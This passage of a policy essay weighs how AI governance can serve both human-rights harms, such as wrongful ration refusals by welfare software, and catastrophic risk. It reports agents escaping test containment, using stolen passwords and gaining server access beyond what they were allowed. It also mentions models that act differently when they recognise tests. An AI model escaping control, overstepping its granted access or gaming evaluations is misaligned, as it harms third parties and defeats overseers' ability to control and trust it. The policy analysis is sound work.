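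Many people would set the threshold for a serious incident by the size of the loss, say a death or $1 million in damage, but this would miss incidents that matter to both concerns. If a ration is worth $10 a month, each wrong refusal costs a family $120 a year. Ten thousand such refusals would cost $1.2 million, but an agency that assessed each one separately would never have to report any of them, so the law has to count mistakes by system. With agents, an escape that damages nothing may still be an important warning. The OECD already faces this problem in its public database of AI incidents, where each entry explains whether an event counts as an "incident" or a "hazard", as the OECD's *UN Human Rights Chief Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) shows. For agents, the trigger for reporting should be what the system did.

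An escaped agent may still be using stolen passwords while its developers write their report, which is the reason for the 24-hour limit. OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one, according to Katanich. The widow's case is just as urgent for her, but she needs food quickly, and the investigation can follow. An agency could restore her ration as soon as she complains and recover the money later if she turns out to own a car. Some people would abuse this, and the agency would have to accept some losses.

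**Verification.** Suppose the agency has refused 100,000 people. An auditor picks 400 refusals at random, visits the households and finds that 20 refusals, or 5%, were wrong. The auditor can then estimate that the software wrongly refused about 5,000 people, and be fairly confident that the true figure is between 2,900 and 7,100. If the agency relied on complaints instead, and only one in 50 of those 5,000 people complained, it would know of 100.

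The same method would be nearly useless for the agent. If 10 out of 10 million test records show an escape, a random sample of 400 has about a 0.04% chance of including one. The verifier needs the full set of records and software to search it, and even that search can miss things, as Anthropic's first review of its own tests did. A single inspectorate could therefore use the same legal powers and reporting form in both cases, but it would need security engineers for the agent and statisticians and fieldworkers for the other case.

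**Secrecy.** The agency should publish the rules its software applies and how often the software makes mistakes, because families can't challenge a method they don't know about. But publishing the flaw that let the agent out would help the next attacker, so the company should tell the authority and the victims immediately and the public once engineers have fixed it.

The widow has a clear claim to her ration and to the back payments. Hugging Face can sue. People whose data was stored on its servers may never learn of the break-in, and an escape that damaged nothing has no victim to compensate, so the only useful remedy may be to change how the company runs its tests.

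As worded, Türk's request is too narrow, though. He asked the countries hosting leading AI companies to require reports from those companies. That would have covered OpenAI's agents but not the case in Telangana, a state with no leading AI laboratory, where the government ran the software. For incident reporting to serve both concerns, it has to be required of whoever uses a system as well as whoever built it, including public agencies.

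CFG proposes that reports go to the UN human rights office, the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and that an expert group of governments develop common audit methods. The three agencies would know what to do with a pattern of wrongful refusals, but none of them specialises in containing a cyberattack. Many governments would also struggle with the technical work. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, argues that most states lack the capacity to regulate the most advanced AI and will import rules and tools that others designed.

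### Liability, audits and red lines

Liability means that whoever causes the harm pays for it. At the Global Dialogue's session on human rights, one speaker warned that when AI makes a decision without a human, "Responsibility can disappear into the system", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A court can still hold someone responsible. For the widow, the most useful rule would make the agency prove that its refusal was right, since she can't see the software. For AI agents, governments could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims would get paid even if the damage exceeded the company's assets. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe, so liability is a better remedy for present harms than for existential risk. Compulsory insurance would also be much harder for a start-up in Nairobi to afford than for OpenAI.

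Audits can catch a fault before anyone gets hurt. CFG suggests measuring the gap between the autonomy that the law allows an AI system and the autonomy it has in practice. This measure is useful because it applies to both concerns. Suppose the law says that an official makes every decision on rations and the software only advises. If officials overrule the software once in a thousand cases, the software is in effect deciding. An AI agent that is allowed to use one server but gains access to a second has exceeded its permitted autonomy more obviously. An auditor could report both gaps to the same authority, though a small gap might be harmless in one system and disastrous in another.

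Red lines are the simplest of these measures to explain, and some already exist in law. The European Union bans AI that scores people on their behaviour or predicts whether an individual will commit a crime, and it bans most real-time facial recognition by police in public places, Katanich reports. A ban on AI-generated sexual images made without consent takes effect in December 2026. These are all limits on use, and they protect people from harms that AI already causes, so red lines can address more than extinction risk. Limits on how a system behaves are harder to write, because lawmakers need a test that shows whether it could, for example, improve itself without permission, and a model may behave differently when it recognises the test.

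### Who gets the chips and the models?

Measures that serve both concerns are easier to support than those that protect people from one danger but leave others worse off.

Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so limiting chip exports can make it harder for others to build a dangerous system. It can also hinder harmless model development, for example at a university in Ghana. Limits on publishing a model's weights keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but they also prevent a ministry from adapting it to a local language and running it on its own machines. These limits hurt poorer countries most, because they have the fewest chips and models of their own. Many governments have also committed to the opposite policy. The New Delhi Declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March 2026, emphasises open-source and accessible AI, according to a May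 2026 South Centre policy brief.

One possible compromise is to set the limit high. Training takes thousands of chips at once, so an exporter could exempt any order below, say, 5,000. The university that wants 500 would be unaffected. But someone could get 80,000 chips by placing 20 orders of 4,000, so the exporter would have to find out who the real buyers were. A chip threshold also does little about published weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

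Another option is for a company to keep a powerful model's weights and let people use the model over the internet. The company can then block dangerous requests, but it can also raise its price or cut off a country that its home government dislikes. Somalia's president called this dependence digital colonialism.

Public computing resources would reduce the dependence. The Southern coalitions' "CERN for AI" would give researchers from developing countries machines that no single company or government controls, and its managers could keep records and refuse dangerous projects. The obstacle is money. António Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, but a data centre in the Asia-Pacific region costs at least $5 million to $6 million per megawatt to build, according to the South Centre brief. At $6 million, the whole fund would build 500 megawatts, which is less than four megawatts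 for each member of the Group of 77. The fund is also supposed to pay for skills and data. Running the centres would cost extra, and maintenance can cost 15–25% more in tropical climates. The fund could support a few shared centres, but it would not make every country independent.

The coalitions proposed common but differentiated responsibilities mainly as a reason for richer countries to pay. The principle could also be used to decide which countries accept limits. Türk came close to this when he wrote that the few states hosting leading AI companies have a "particular obligation" to hold them accountable. Under this approach, the United States and China would accept inspections and limits on the largest systems and contribute to public computing centres. Countries without such systems would only have to report serious incidents and refuse to shelter developers avoiding the rules. This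 seems fairer than a uniform limit, and it avoids the coalitions' problem of measuring each country's responsibility for past harm, because obligations would depend on which countries host the systems now. However, it would require the consent of the United States and China, and neither has agreed to it.

### What should stay secret?

Rights groups usually want companies and governments to publish more. People who worry about catastrophe sometimes want them to publish less, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus could help someone else make it. Secrecy that is too broad prevents people affected by an AI system from finding out why they were refused, or whether the company knew about a danger and kept quiet, while secrecy that is too narrow exposes everyone to misuse.

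Most compromises involve several levels of disclosure. The public learns that an incident happened, who was responsible and how many people it affected. A verifier sees everything and releases technical details after a fixed period, unless there is a good reason to withhold them. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, interviewed by CIVICUS, wants any treaty on red lines to include verification that others can audit and an independent oversight body. That body could apply such a rule. The verifier should also judge the reasons for secrecy, since a company may be tempted to describe an embarrassing fact as a dangerous one.

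This arrangement still leaves open who may see the full record. If only British and American institutes can, a health minister in Malawi has to trust their word about a system that Malawian clinics use. Giving testers from the Global South access on the same terms would help reduce that dependence and address the complaint about representation. Each additional person with access makes a leak somewhat more likely, so all testers should be vetted carefully, including those in London.

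### Would slower development hurt poorer countries?

Some rights campaigners now want to slow AI down as well. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports a call to stop developing the most advanced systems. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, joined AI experts and Nobel laureates in rejecting the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

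Türk's rejection of the argument that safety measures slow innovation is too convenient. His favourite comparison is with the testing of medicines, which he acknowledged can take a long time, and some patients get worse while they wait. Slower AI innovation would also harm some people, though it is unclear whom.

How much a slowdown in AI development would hurt a poor country depends on what else limits its use of AI. Suppose a new medical model normally takes three years to become cheap enough for a rural clinic, and the clinic won't have reliable electricity for five. If developers delay the model by a year, the clinic loses nothing, because it still couldn't have used the model any sooner. A clinic in the capital that already has power loses a year of better diagnoses. So a slowdown would hurt well-connected cities in the South before it hurt the villages, and many places would benefit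 more from faster work on the power grid than from faster AI development. A delay would also give call-centre workers in Manila more time to find other work, and testers more time to check models in Tigrinya.

One compromise would be to slow only the training of the most powerful new systems, which could meet much of Pakistan's objection that a few actors would set the pace for everyone. Countries could go on using and adapting existing models, and could do so faster if richer countries paid for electricity, skills and shared computers. But the limit would be hard to define because the frontier moves. As chips and methods improve, a limit that affects only the largest laboratories this year could stop a university project in three years unless somebody keeps raising it. Countries that hope to catch up would reasonably want a vote on when to raise it.

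### Who watches the state?

Almost every remedy here would give governments more power to inspect companies, collect reports or trace chip buyers. In the speech where he asked for guarantees around AI, Türk also said that digital surveillance was becoming a stronger tool of repression in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. A law that lets a ministry read an AI company's records to look for terrorists would also let it read what journalists and opposition parties ask their chatbots. Such a law would harm them, along with anyone the software flagged by mistake.

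Most of the people flagged would be innocent because the people a government is looking for are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100 million users are trying to make a biological weapon, and a filter catches all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. Police would have about 100,000 innocent people on their list, or 10,000 for every guilty one. They might still want the list, since a single attack could kill millions. But they could not investigate everyone on it properly, and a government with bad intentions would have an excuse to investigate anyone it liked.

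One way to reduce the conflict is to direct oversight at companies and AI systems, and leave users alone as far as possible. An inspector doesn't need to read anybody's conversations to test whether a model will explain how to make a virus. Companies can block dangerous requests themselves and hand over a user's records only when a court orders it. The inspectors can work for a body independent of the police and security services. A red line against mass surveillance would also have to bind the governments that enforce the other red lines, or they could violate it in the name of safety.

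These protections work best where courts are independent, and judicial independence is hard to rely on in the countries on Türk's list. The South Centre brief reports that the Group of 77 and China has asked for the Global Dialogue to keep a strong intergovernmental focus. That would let the governments that need oversight design much of it. An activist in a repressive state might sensibly prefer a foreign institute to inspect the AI systems used there, but many of the South's ministers have gone to the UN to end that kind of dependence.
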